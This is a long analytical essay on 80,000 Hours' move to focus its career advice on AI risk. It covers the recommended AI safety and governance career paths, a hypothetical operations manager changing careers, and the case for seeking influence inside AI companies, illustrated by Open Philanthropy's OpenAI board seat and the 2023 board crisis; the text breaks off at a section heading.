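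This led to a worry about losing newcomers, because many people come to AI risk through another cause. In a survey zdgroff cited, about 30% of people in the movement said they would not have become involved if it had not focused on their top cause. He added that existential risk was not most members' top cause. Romain Barbe, who translated the career guide into French, said he would have skipped a website about AI careers and perhaps not found effective altruism for years. He later made AI the largest part of his giving. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals whom urgency would motivate more. She also thought a smaller audience could do more good in total, because careers differ so much in impact. The survey can't settle the disagreement, because it asked people who had already joined to imagine a different past and could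 not reach those whom a message about AI would have attracted.

People also complained about the process. Plaut found it odd that the staff of one organisation should take a decision likely to change the character of the whole movement, though he did not want a public vote. Others wanted more warning so that smaller advisers could prepare. Messinger said 80,000 Hours had been talking about the shift for more than a year, and Fenwick said it had published the strategy so that others could plan around it, but the smaller advisers still had no lead time. When someone suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism quickly build a replacement, its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said he wanted one to exist but that his organisation was probably not the right home for it at that point. Bowerman apologised for the tone of the announcement, which several readers thought showed little awareness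 of what other causes were losing.

Some critics disputed the reasoning itself. Shorter timelines make AI more urgent, but zdgroff, who worked on AI full time, doubted that the case for AGI as an existential risk had become stronger. He also argued that AI comes first only if one gives great weight to the far future, and perhaps only if one lets a small chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else. Koehler thought the risk was high enough that the ranking did not rely on small chances, though she allowed that it might require some concern for future beings. Another commenter replied that people don't need to be longtermists to worry about dying soon. That is a good reason to care about AI risk, but it does not show that work on AI does more good than the best work on factory farming or malaria, which was the comparison at issue.

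80,000 Hours set no condition for returning to a broader focus. Bowerman wrote that the organisation would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. Commenters asked when it would do so and whether it would publish the list. One proposal was that it commit in advance to broadening its focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a chosen test by 2030. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) still said only that its work would change if it no longer thought AI the most pressing problem. A reversal also becomes harder as the organisation grows. In *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, Koehler (2026) advertised eight positions that spring and hoped for applicants who cared about making advanced AI go well. Such people suit the current strategy and are probably less likely than others to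 conclude that it was a mistake.

### From the book to the appeal

Todd's book, subtitled *How to Have a Fulfilling Career that Does Good*, came out in May 2026. It grew out of the general career guide, and 80,000 Hours had decided in 2025 to go ahead with it despite the new focus. The text was nearly ready, 80,000 Hours had a contract with a publisher, and the staff thought the book would reach more people and teach them to think about impact. Fenwick had also cited it as a reason to see the downsides of the shift as less stark.

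By the time it appeared, Todd was using interviews about it to discuss AI. In one, according to Qureshi's summary, he set out scenarios for the arrival of powerful AI, argued that people without technical training could help, and offered a plan for moving into the field within months. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* promoted the same interview with a forecast from some leading AI researchers of a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research during 2026. The strategy document from that month called AI the top problem "by a considerable margin" and gave a deliberately cautious forecast that AI able to do most economically valuable mental work was likely by 2040 and might come much sooner.

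All twelve posts that 80,000 Hours published in its newsletter between 24 September and 30 November were about AI. One described how cyberattacks by AI might lead to human extinction, and another discussed ways to slow AI development. The last was Rodriguez's appeal.

Rodriguez addressed people who already thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might be only a year or two away. She told them to make a plan that week and to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She said frontier companies were close to handing AI development over to their own models. She warned that if progress then accelerated as some experts expected, the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, with systems nobody could control or switch off. She mentioned the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was most of a decade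 away and had since suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within months.

The earlier advice was much less certain. In 2022, 80,000 Hours was very uncertain about the risk from AI, which it estimated over a century. In March 2025 it was "taking a bet", and Fenwick assured people in other fields that it was "incredibly valuable" for their work to continue. Bowerman said he did not want anyone in global health or animal welfare to feel bad about their work. Twenty months later, Rodriguez asked those same people to stop that work, because she no longer saw "much uncertainty about the most important thing to work on".

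She was less certain about the timing, and said there might be more than a year left. Her case therefore rested on a possibility, as the case for working on AI always had. Earlier in 2026 her own organisation had put the chance of AGI by 2030 below one half. The staff may well have changed their minds by November, since AI had advanced quickly in between, but a forecast that moves later in the winter and much earlier by the following autumn could move again. Leaving a malaria programme is harder to reverse than a forecast. A real chance that only a year remains gives people who are free to move, and who would be good at the work, a strong reason to apply at once, but it is much weaker support for being almost certain that everyone else should follow them.

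## Which jobs are recommended now, and how is each meant to reduce risk?

People who answer Rodriguez's appeal can do work other than research. In September 2026 the AI careers page of 80,000 Hours listed nine paths that focus on AI: governance and policy, technical safety research, fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and funding people so that the field grows), security, hardware, advocacy, grantmaking, work on China, and macrostrategy (research on the broadest questions about how the arrival of advanced AI might go). It listed operations management, journalism and founding new organisations under "other top paths", although AI safety groups also want people with these skills.

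Each path is meant to lower the risk through a chain of steps. The last step usually depends on others, such as a company that adopts a technique or a government that enforces a rule.

| Path | Usual background | Typical employers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Mathematics, programming or machine learning; most research leads have a PhD | Frontier AI companies, METR, Apollo Research, Britain's AI Security Institute, universities |
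| Governance and policy | A policy or law degree, technical expertise, or time in a political office | Congress, federal agencies, state governments, think tanks |
| Information security | Experience in conventional security | AI companies, security start-ups, governments |
| AI hardware | Chip design, electrical engineering or secure computing | Chip and cloud companies, think tanks, export-control agencies |
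| Fieldbuilding | Teaching, community organising or running programmes | Course providers, research fellowships |
| Communications | Journalism, marketing, video or public relations | Advocacy groups, news outlets, research organisations |
| Operations | Management in a start-up, nonprofit, consultancy or finance | Almost any AI safety organisation |
| Grantmaking | Good judgement and knowledge of the field, sometimes without much work experience | Coefficient Giving and other funders |
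| Founding organisations | A record of running projects | The founder's own organisation, usually on a grant |

### Technical research and policy

Most technical safety researchers do experiments. They spend much of the week programming, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. A researcher thinks of a way to test whether an existing model is dangerous, writes the code, runs it and interprets the results. Some try to work out what is happening inside a model (interpretability). Others look for ways to stop a model from doing harm even if its training has left it with bad aims (control). Far fewer jobs involve proving theorems about how future systems might behave.

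For this work to reduce risk, someone has to find a method that detects or prevents dangerous behaviour, the method has to keep working as models become more capable, and companies have to use it. 80,000 Hours warns that finding such a method may be very difficult, because a safe model must also stay competitive with less safe ones. Researchers disagree so strongly about approaches that some will probably consider a newcomer's project useless, and some projects have critics who think they increase the danger. In model testing, the weakest step is getting companies to act on the results. METR can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't stop a company from releasing it, so testing does little to reduce risk unless a company rule or a law sets out what happens after a bad result.

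The standard for entry is high but fairly concrete. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. Neither test requires a doctorate. The median software engineer in the San Francisco area earned $222,000 in 2020, and 80,000 Hours thinks that AI jobs often pay more, including safety jobs at nonprofits. Many of these jobs are at frontier AI companies, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether to take them.

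In policy, a congressional aide might spend the week briefing a member before a hearing, meeting researchers and lobbyists, and arguing over the wording of a bill. Aides to individual members cover many subjects and also answer constituents, so committee staff usually have more influence on AI legislation. Think tank work is closer to research. The *Opportunities Board* advertised a post paying $120,000 to $200,000 for a technical governance researcher to analyse proposed policies and standards and help design better ones.

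To reduce risk, a good idea for a rule has to be adopted and enforced, and then change what companies do. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* identifies implementation as the weak point and uses the opioid crisis as a warning. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving up deaths, which kept rising through 2022. A forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, places the weak point earlier in the process. It describes four stages for a policymaker: knowing that serious people are worried, being convinced, pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when that requires some personal sacrifice. On this view, more research papers will not help much while so few policymakers have reached the later stages.

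The first diagnosis calls for people who can draft and administer rules, and the second for people who can persuade. Which skills matter more probably depends on the place. Rodriguez mentions several proposals in Congress to slow frontier AI or ban automated AI research, and these need votes before anyone can implement them. California already requires the biggest companies to report how they manage catastrophic risks, so officials there need to know what a good report looks like.

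Most US federal jobs require citizenship, many are partisan, and a past donation to one party can rule out jobs with the other. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service post because promotion is slow. It thinks better of state governments, which move faster and attract fewer applicants, although Congress could override what they do. It also thinks government work is more likely to do accidental harm than most other governance jobs, partly because a bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. For example, an official might help pass a weak rule that convinces people the danger is under control.

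### Securing models and controlling chips

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A security engineer at an AI company might therefore spend the week looking for ways into the data centre, testing staff access to the weights and building better defences. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* recommends this path to people who have security experience or can gain it quickly, because the methods still resemble ordinary information security.

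*The AI infrastructure security shortlist* sets out how a defence should spread. A policy research organisation such as RAND identifies an objective, for instance protecting model weights from theft. An AI company or a start-up then does the engineering. Finally, other companies buy the result, or adopt it because it has become part of an industry standard, free software or the law.

The last stage looks weakest. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most companies were at security level 2 or 3, while keeping out the most capable states would require level 5. Reaching that level might take five years of research and enormous investment. That is an older assessment, and companies may have improved since. They also have their own reasons to protect a valuable trade secret. But a company bears the whole cost of its level 5 security and gets only part of the benefit,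 since a stolen model endangers everyone. This is a good reason to have security specialists in government as well as in the companies.

Hardware experts can also help governments track and restrict the specialised chips used to train the most capable models. Training takes huge numbers of these chips, and few companies can make them, so they are easier to control than software. An engineer might design a chip that records how its owner uses it, or advise the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, on which chips a rule should cover. If this works, a government can see who is training a powerful model, and two rival countries can check that each is keeping an agreement. But someone has to make the rule or agreement first, and chips already in data centres would lack the new features. The path suits people who already know chips much better than those who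 would have to start with a degree in electrical engineering.

### Recruiting and persuading

A fieldbuilder might spend the week choosing participants for a course, finding mentors for junior researchers and organising a conference. This path takes more steps to reduce risk than any other, because each recruit has to learn the subject, find a job and then do work that reduces the risk. But one fieldbuilder can bring in several researchers a year, which is better than doing one researcher's work if the recruits would not have come anyway and somebody has time to supervise them. 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting research jobs, so a fieldbuilder who trains research managers may do more good than one who fills another introductory course.

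Communications covers journalism, campaigning, video and press work. 80,000 Hours says that most writing about AI safety has been by and for insiders, so the field needs people who can explain it to everyone else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says this was deliberate, because people in the field thought private access to executives and policymakers mattered more than reaching the public, who weren't drafting policies. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* identifies neglected work such as showing decision-makers what dangerous models can do, preparing material for newsrooms and organising peaceful public action. These projects have less prestige than research but may do more good if little time is left.

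Better explanations are meant to raise public concern, which is then meant to lead politicians and companies to act. One poll cited by 80,000 Hours found that 65% of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so persuading one more person to agree makes little difference. The difficult part is getting that agreement to affect votes or persuade officials to take risks. Campaigners can also do damage by associating AI safety with one party, which makes it easier for the other party to dismiss.

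### Running, funding and founding organisations

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes operations jobs that go well beyond routine office administration. A chief operating officer helps set an organisation's strategy and builds the hiring, pay and management systems needed to carry it out. A chief of staff might sit in on the chief executive's meetings, answer their email and run a hiring round. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that this freed the chief executive for more urgent strategic questions. A programme manager designs and runs fellowships, workshops or events. One expert found good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers because fewer people want the job.

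The case for these jobs is that they make other people more productive. A manager who makes 20 researchers 10% more productive adds as much as two extra researchers. But good management increases the output of whatever the organisation is doing, even if its research agenda is useless. The choice of employer may therefore be an operations manager's most important decision, and it requires some understanding of the research.

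Grantmakers read proposals, question applicants, decide which grants to renew and increasingly look for people to start new projects. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* advertised jobs at Coefficient Giving, which expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI that year. It predicted that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, the job often stayed unfilled and the money went unspent for another year.

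If a grantmaker moves $30 million that would otherwise have gone out a year later, their contribution is the value of spending it sooner and perhaps better. That value could be very large if only a year or two remains, but modest if there is plenty of time. The main weakness is that the job depends on good judgement, and a bad grant may do nothing or make things worse. One commenter thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

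Another commenter, who sometimes makes grants for a different fund, questioned whether there was a shortage. He could immediately name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. If temporary grantmakers could find such opportunities in a month or two, he didn't see why Coefficient Giving should need so many more staff. The reply was that some of these groups wanted other donors, some could use more money only in ways that fell below the funder's standard, and some were queuing for review. Most of the new staff would also do the slower work of identifying gaps, recruiting founders and helping set up organisations. This is a reasonable answer for new projects, but the queue suggests that reviewing proven groups faster would get some of the money out without hiring anyone.

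Founding an organisation is the least predictable path. Founders spend their time raising money, hiring and changing the plan. Coefficient Giving's list of gaps included a credible scorecard for AI companies. For a scorecard to reduce risk, someone must produce fair ratings, people must notice them, and companies must care enough about a bad mark to change. It is doubtful that companies will care enough, and a founder can't know in advance. A failed organisation also uses up the time of staff who could have worked elsewhere. But if nobody else would have started the project, the founder's counterfactual impact is nearly everything it achieves.

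### What employers say they lack

In 2025 Conor Barnes and Todd asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring. The leaders found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI safety, according to *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). The list of shortages published by Sudhanshu Kasewa, an 80,000 Hours adviser, includes founders, grantmakers, technical research leads, policy entrepreneurs (people who get new policies adopted) and people who carry policies out. It also includes people to work on international cooperation and supporting staff of all kinds. In May 2026 Todd said organisations were asking for people to manage, hire, do the accounts and find offices. He called communications another huge bottleneck and saw a continuing need in policy and government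 (Qureshi).

The lists differ, but most of the shortages are of people who can run something and already understand AI safety. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that the employers interviewed had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. The 80,000 Hours survey was more encouraging for beginners. Several respondents thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. BlueDot put more weight on a strong record, which might come from years of work or a few impressive projects. Since BlueDot provides the courses, it had little reason to exaggerate how much employers want beyond a course, so beginners should probably take its warning seriously.

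These are surveys of what employers say, and a post can be hard to fill because the employer is too particular. Employers who badly need managers could pay more, or hire good managers and teach them about AI. Yet 80,000 Hours' advisers describe the move into these jobs as an "impact sabbatical", in which an experienced professional takes a lower salary for a few years. Requiring prior knowledge is reasonable for senior jobs, because a chief operating officer who doesn't understand the organisation's mission can't set its budget or choose its partners. The case is weaker for someone who will run payroll, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the standard is usually lower for narrow jobs such as building HR or IT systems.

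Job advertisements are another measure of demand. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the AI safety and security jobs advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board in the three years to March 2026, about 100 a month across all organisations, professions and levels of seniority. The field offers a choice of work, but the labour market is still small, and many of the jobs would suit only a few of the people who read the advertisements.

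### Three priorities for a short deadline

By late 2026 Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving thought most people should be doing one of three things, which Rodriguez lists as influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that can produce useful results quickly. People can influence companies as employees or from outside, for instance at the Midas Project, which tells the public what AI companies are doing. Fast policy work includes promoting state laws, as groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project do, and working in government offices that deal directly with AI. Quick research includes testing models at METR, Apollo Research or Britain's AI Security Institute. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and some of the groups she named.

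Zabel told people already at frontier companies that how they used their voice might matter more than anything else they did there. Rodriguez added that their voice would matter only until AI could do their jobs.

Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, makes a similar case for speed. He had wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025, which did not happen. He thinks the best remaining hope is to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort people would have made if AI had advanced more slowly, though he isn't sure even this is possible. His argument favours jobs working on a simple bill that could pass this year over jobs working on a perfect one that needs three more years of research.

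The three priorities leave out much of what 80,000 Hours recommends. They omit fieldbuilding, although Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel* says that Zabel ran the funder's fieldbuilding team from 2018 to 2024. Fieldbuilding can be slow, since an undergraduate recruited today may not be useful for several years. Macrostrategy and new chip designs are also slow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives two more examples of slow work, supporting candidates for junior political offices and building an AI safety community in China. Both could matter a great deal by 2035 but hardly at all by 2028. The priorities don't name operations or grantmaking either, but someone who manages METR's hiring contributes to the research.

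Whether quick work is the better choice depends on how likely a short deadline is and how much more results count when time is short. Suppose one project would take six months and do 10 units of good, while another would take three years and do 40 units, but would achieve nothing if the decisive period came first. If there is a 20% chance that only a year is left, and otherwise plenty of time, the slow project does 32 units of good on average and the quick one does 10. If results count equally whenever they arrive, the quick project is better only when the chance of a short deadline is above 75%. At a 20% chance, it is better only if results count more than 12 times as much when time is short, and at a 50% chance, more than three times as much.

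There are good reasons to think they do count for more. Fewer people would be working on the problem, and Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that preparing for systems like today's is easier than preparing for those of 2040. Forethought adds that people who do urgent research now can turn to other problems if the deadline passes, so quick work keeps some of its value either way. These arguments could justify a factor of three more easily than a factor of 12. Zabel's priorities therefore make good sense for someone who thinks a short deadline is as likely as not, but someone who gives it one chance in five would need much stronger assumptions to justify them. Her job may also affect her list, because her team exists to find projects that would help if AI arrived soon.

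80,000 Hours has not fully reconciled its older advice with this urgency. In its review of technical research, it still says that the decision to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines. A PhD takes four to six years, so a student who began in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. 80,000 Hours argues that students can do useful research along the way and leave if the deadline moves closer. That is true for a student with a good supervisor and a relevant topic, but two years of required courses would be a poor use of the time Rodriguez thinks is left.

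### Courses, fellowships and the three-month plan

Employers in the 2025 survey repeatedly named certain training programmes. BlueDot's courses came first in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, followed by the Talos Fellowship, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the ERA and Pivotal fellowships. A course teaches the main arguments and introduces people to others at the same stage. BlueDot's course on frontier AI governance takes six days full time, or longer alongside a job. MATS participants do a research project under an experienced mentor, which gives them research to show employers and a reference from someone in the field. Most MATS mentors do empirical work.

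Policy fellowships, such as those of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, place people in government or think tanks, and many require an advanced degree. Fewer such programmes exist for managers and other generalists, who usually have to learn on the job or through their own projects.

Matt Beard, another 80,000 Hours adviser, has turned advice he often repeats into a plan for entering the field in about three months. It starts with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, with the aim of being able to talk for half an hour with someone at an AI safety conference and leave them thinking that you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. Next, you try small pieces of work, over a weekend or a few evenings, to find out what you are good at. Then you talk to people in the field, apply for jobs, and publish projects for employers to judge. He suggests sending about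 a quarter of the applications to dream jobs, half to realistic ones and the rest to safer jobs that build skills.

Publishing work can lead to a job in unexpected ways. Rodriguez's colleague Luca noticed that people had trouble finding AI safety jobs and built a platform to match them with vacancies. Someone who had seen it recommended him to 80,000 Hours, which hired him. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes another fast move. The writer expected to need years of preparation but found a policy job three months after leaving software engineering, and warns that the story may not apply to anyone else.

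Beard thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can make the change in three months. His evidence is that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps, but that doesn't show how many people followed them without finding work. He says people without relevant experience may first need to spend a year in an intermediate job, such as software engineer or congressional aide. Three months is therefore a reasonable target for someone who already has a skill that AI safety groups need, but optimistic for someone who has to learn one.

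### An operations manager makes the move

Rodriguez gave the example of Anca Florescu as someone who could make the change. Florescu had spent about 15 years running operations at a fast-growing education company with no connection to AI. Suppose a manager called Ruth has similar experience, a full-time job and two children. She can hire people and manage a budget, but she has never read a paper on AI safety.

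Ruth starts with the reading. 24 hours of reading would take nearly seven weeks at the half hour a day that Beard suggests. She could halve that by reading for an hour a day, or take a BlueDot course during a week's holiday. She might also book a call with 80,000 Hours, which advises mid-career managers partly because they can't spare weeks for conferences and courses.

Next she has to decide which jobs to aim for. She could become a chief operating officer, but that job requires a good understanding of AI safety strategy. Being director of operations at a medium-sized nonprofit is more realistic, and building an HR system would be safer still. She writes to people at the organisations she likes and asks, as Todd recommends, how her skills might help and what she should do in the next three months to be the best candidate.

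Ruth's biggest difficulty is that managers, unlike researchers, have little work to show an employer, and nobody outside her company has seen hers. So she writes a short plan for a nonprofit that wants to grow from 40 staff to 80 in a year, as at least one AI safety organisation intends to do. If a tenth of the original staff leave, it will have to make 44 hires, or nearly one a week. Ruth works out who would conduct the interviews, when the organisation would need more managers, and what it should do differently if AI research speeds up halfway through the year. She publishes the plan and asks for criticism. The plan takes her a few weekends and shows that she can manage growth and has thought about why this kind of organisation is different.

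By the tenth week Ruth has sent eight applications: two for chief operating officer, four for director of operations, and two for narrower jobs. The forms ask why she wants to work on AI safety and what she thinks of the organisation's approach. Many experienced candidates fail on these questions, often without learning why. Ruth can't send the same answer to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a detailed theory of the danger that affects everything it does, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank with much less of a shared view.

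Ruth will also be competing with people who have much less experience. Many AI safety organisations promote their own junior staff because senior managers who share their outlook are hard to hire. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Ruth's 15 years may therefore count for less than she expects against a 27-year-old who has spent three years at the organisation.

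## Why seek influence inside institutions at all?

Safety research and testing reduce risk only if a company or a government acts on the results. This is the basic reason for influence-seeking, which means taking a position, or building a network of people in positions, in order to affect an institution's decisions. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few institutions will largely decide how people build advanced AI.
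2. A small number of people inside them shape the decisions that matter.
3. Too few of those people understand the risks.
4. Chances to change a decision open suddenly and close quickly.
5. People who understand the risks should therefore be in position beforehand.

Open Philanthropy acted on most of this in 2017, when it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The funder's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that it wanted to work closely with the few organisations in industry that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing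 the risks.

### Do a few companies and a few people decide?

Open Philanthropy picked its companies well, since both are still among the leaders nine years later. But they now have more rivals, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and each new rival makes it harder for any company to act alone. Rodriguez (2026) argued in October that this is why the companies can't slow down by themselves. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But a company that slows down could lose customers, investors and researchers to the others. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Once AI does most of the research, a company that pauses for a month could lose several months' progress. Persuading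 one company to stop may therefore only change which company develops advanced AI first.

Karnofsky gave a partial answer in an interview with Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he described a future in which humanity muddles through despite a good deal of incompetence. He thinks safety measures help even if only some companies adopt them, because the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past, and several responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and counter dangerous ones. He also thinks safety work has become more concrete, because people can now tell whether they have solved a problem, whereas much of the earlier work was trying to convince others that there was one.

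This is a good argument for measures that a company can adopt without falling behind, such as better security. It is a weaker argument for a long pause, because a single company that refuses can make the pause pointless. It also depends on the careful companies holding most of the resources, and they may not if their caution drives customers away.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, gives a well-known statement of the second premise. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he argues that ten thoughtful employees who were really concerned about the danger could substantially reduce the risk from an AI company that was otherwise careless about it.

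Several people who replied to *Ten people on the inside* thought this far too hopeful. Shlegeris himself assumes that the ten would have little political capital and could do only what managers found easier to allow than to fight. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, said almost nothing useful could meet that test because nearly every change makes someone else's work harder. Others pointed out that information spreads poorly in a company of a thousand people, that leaders might give the most sensitive work to a small trusted group, and that a company might learn to stop hiring people who worry about AI because they cause trouble. One commenter thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something but ten typical safety researchers probably wouldn't, and another agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

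If influence depends on a rare combination of technical knowledge and skill at office politics, the case for being one of the ten is strong for a few readers and weak for most. It is also weaker at companies that already employ many such people. Shlegeris excludes Anthropic from his argument for this reason, though he thinks it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

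### Is ignorance the problem?

Employers' difficulty in finding people who understand AI safety is some evidence for the third premise. But a shortage of informed colleagues explains bad decisions only if the people in charge would decide differently once they knew more. At AI companies this is doubtful. In 2017 Open Philanthropy already considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it and concerned about the risks. Nine years later, many researchers and leaders across the industry have said that letting AI rapidly improve itself is not consistent with safe development, yet they are still in the race. An employee may add a lot by finding an easier way to be safe or making the unsafe choice less attractive, but will add little by explaining the argument again. The premise is more plausible for elected politicians and their aides, who handle votes on hundreds of subjects and mostly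 have had no reason to study this one.

The fourth premise is about timing. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it was very hard to plan for anything ten or more years away, and that working closely with OpenAI would leave it better placed to react to whatever happened. Karnofsky makes a similar case for individuals in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. He suggests that people who become very good at something, even if it has no obvious use to effective altruism, get to know other highly skilled people and may later have a chance to influence them.

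But a position is useful only while someone holds it. Karnofsky, for example, left OpenAI's board in 2021, two years before its decisive moment. Suppose a company will face one such moment, equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, and a well-placed insider would change the outcome one time in ten. A director who serves for four years then has a 4% chance of making the difference. That could easily justify the effort if the stakes are as high as the advisers believe. But about 24 out of 25 such directors would never make that difference, and their effect on the world would be whatever else they had helped the company do.

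### What Open Philanthropy's seat bought

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader partnership. It would give $10 million a year for three years towards OpenAI's general costs, and Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for more research on alignment, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on what it could achieve through this role than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

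Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, and saw its informal ties with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would make communication easier. But it had also relied largely on its technical advisers to decide that OpenAI was one of the two organisations most worth joining. The people who knew the company best had reasons to think well of it, a common problem when a small community seeks influence through friends.

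Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI didn't particularly need Open Philanthropy's money and was really getting an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together. If he was right, one downside of getting the seat this way was that some researchers may have joined OpenAI partly because a funder known for worrying about AI had vouched for it. Nobody can count those researchers, so this downside is easy to leave out.

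The benefits are nearly as hard to identify. Karnofsky had a substantial share of the formal power, as one of the four directors OpenAI listed after its cofounder Elon Musk left the board in 2018. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed this with him said that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter named no decision that Karnofsky had changed, partly because it was unclear what he could legally disclose, and added that it is hard to prove what difference any director makes.

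The same discussion also covered whether the grant had sped up AI development. The first commenter thought it very unlikely that OpenAI would have failed without the grant. The most likely effect, in their view, was that OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 rather than earlier, because without the grant it would have run short of money sooner. Another commenter compared the research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. On those invented figures, an organisation with $100 million has a 63% chance of a breakthrough, and an extra $30 million raises it to 73%. If OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion that its first backers had promised, the extra money would have made almost no difference. But Musk, one of those backers, left the year after the grant, so the promises may have been less reliable than they looked. The grant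 probably contributed only a little to OpenAI's growth, but there is also little evidence that the board seat made OpenAI safer.

### November 2023

By 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, including Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who also had ties to effective altruism. On 17 November, Toner, McCauley, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and one other director dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

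The directors had the legal power to do this, but they couldn't make employees stay. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them held shares that would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

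Much of the evidence that might have persuaded the staff came out only in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She also said in her deposition that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, who now works for one of Musk's companies, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without telling it. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about accusations of dishonesty, he mostly said he wasn't aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony. The jury rejected Musk's claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it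 was not deciding whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

Toner and McCauley later argued that AI companies can't be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments have to regulate them. Critics thought the directors had nearly destroyed a successful company over a complaint they wouldn't explain. These views are compatible. The testimony makes it fairly likely that the directors had serious grounds, but they still lost because they hadn't prepared the staff to accept their case against Altman.

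This is awkward for the argument for influence-seeking because its premises held up so well. A handful of worried, well-informed people had formal control of a leading AI company, and they used it. Their allies ended up with fewer board seats than before. To use such a power, a director also needs three things that don't come with the seat: senior staff who will stay, an investor who won't offer everyone else a job, and a reason the company's employees will accept.

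### Paul Christiano's seat

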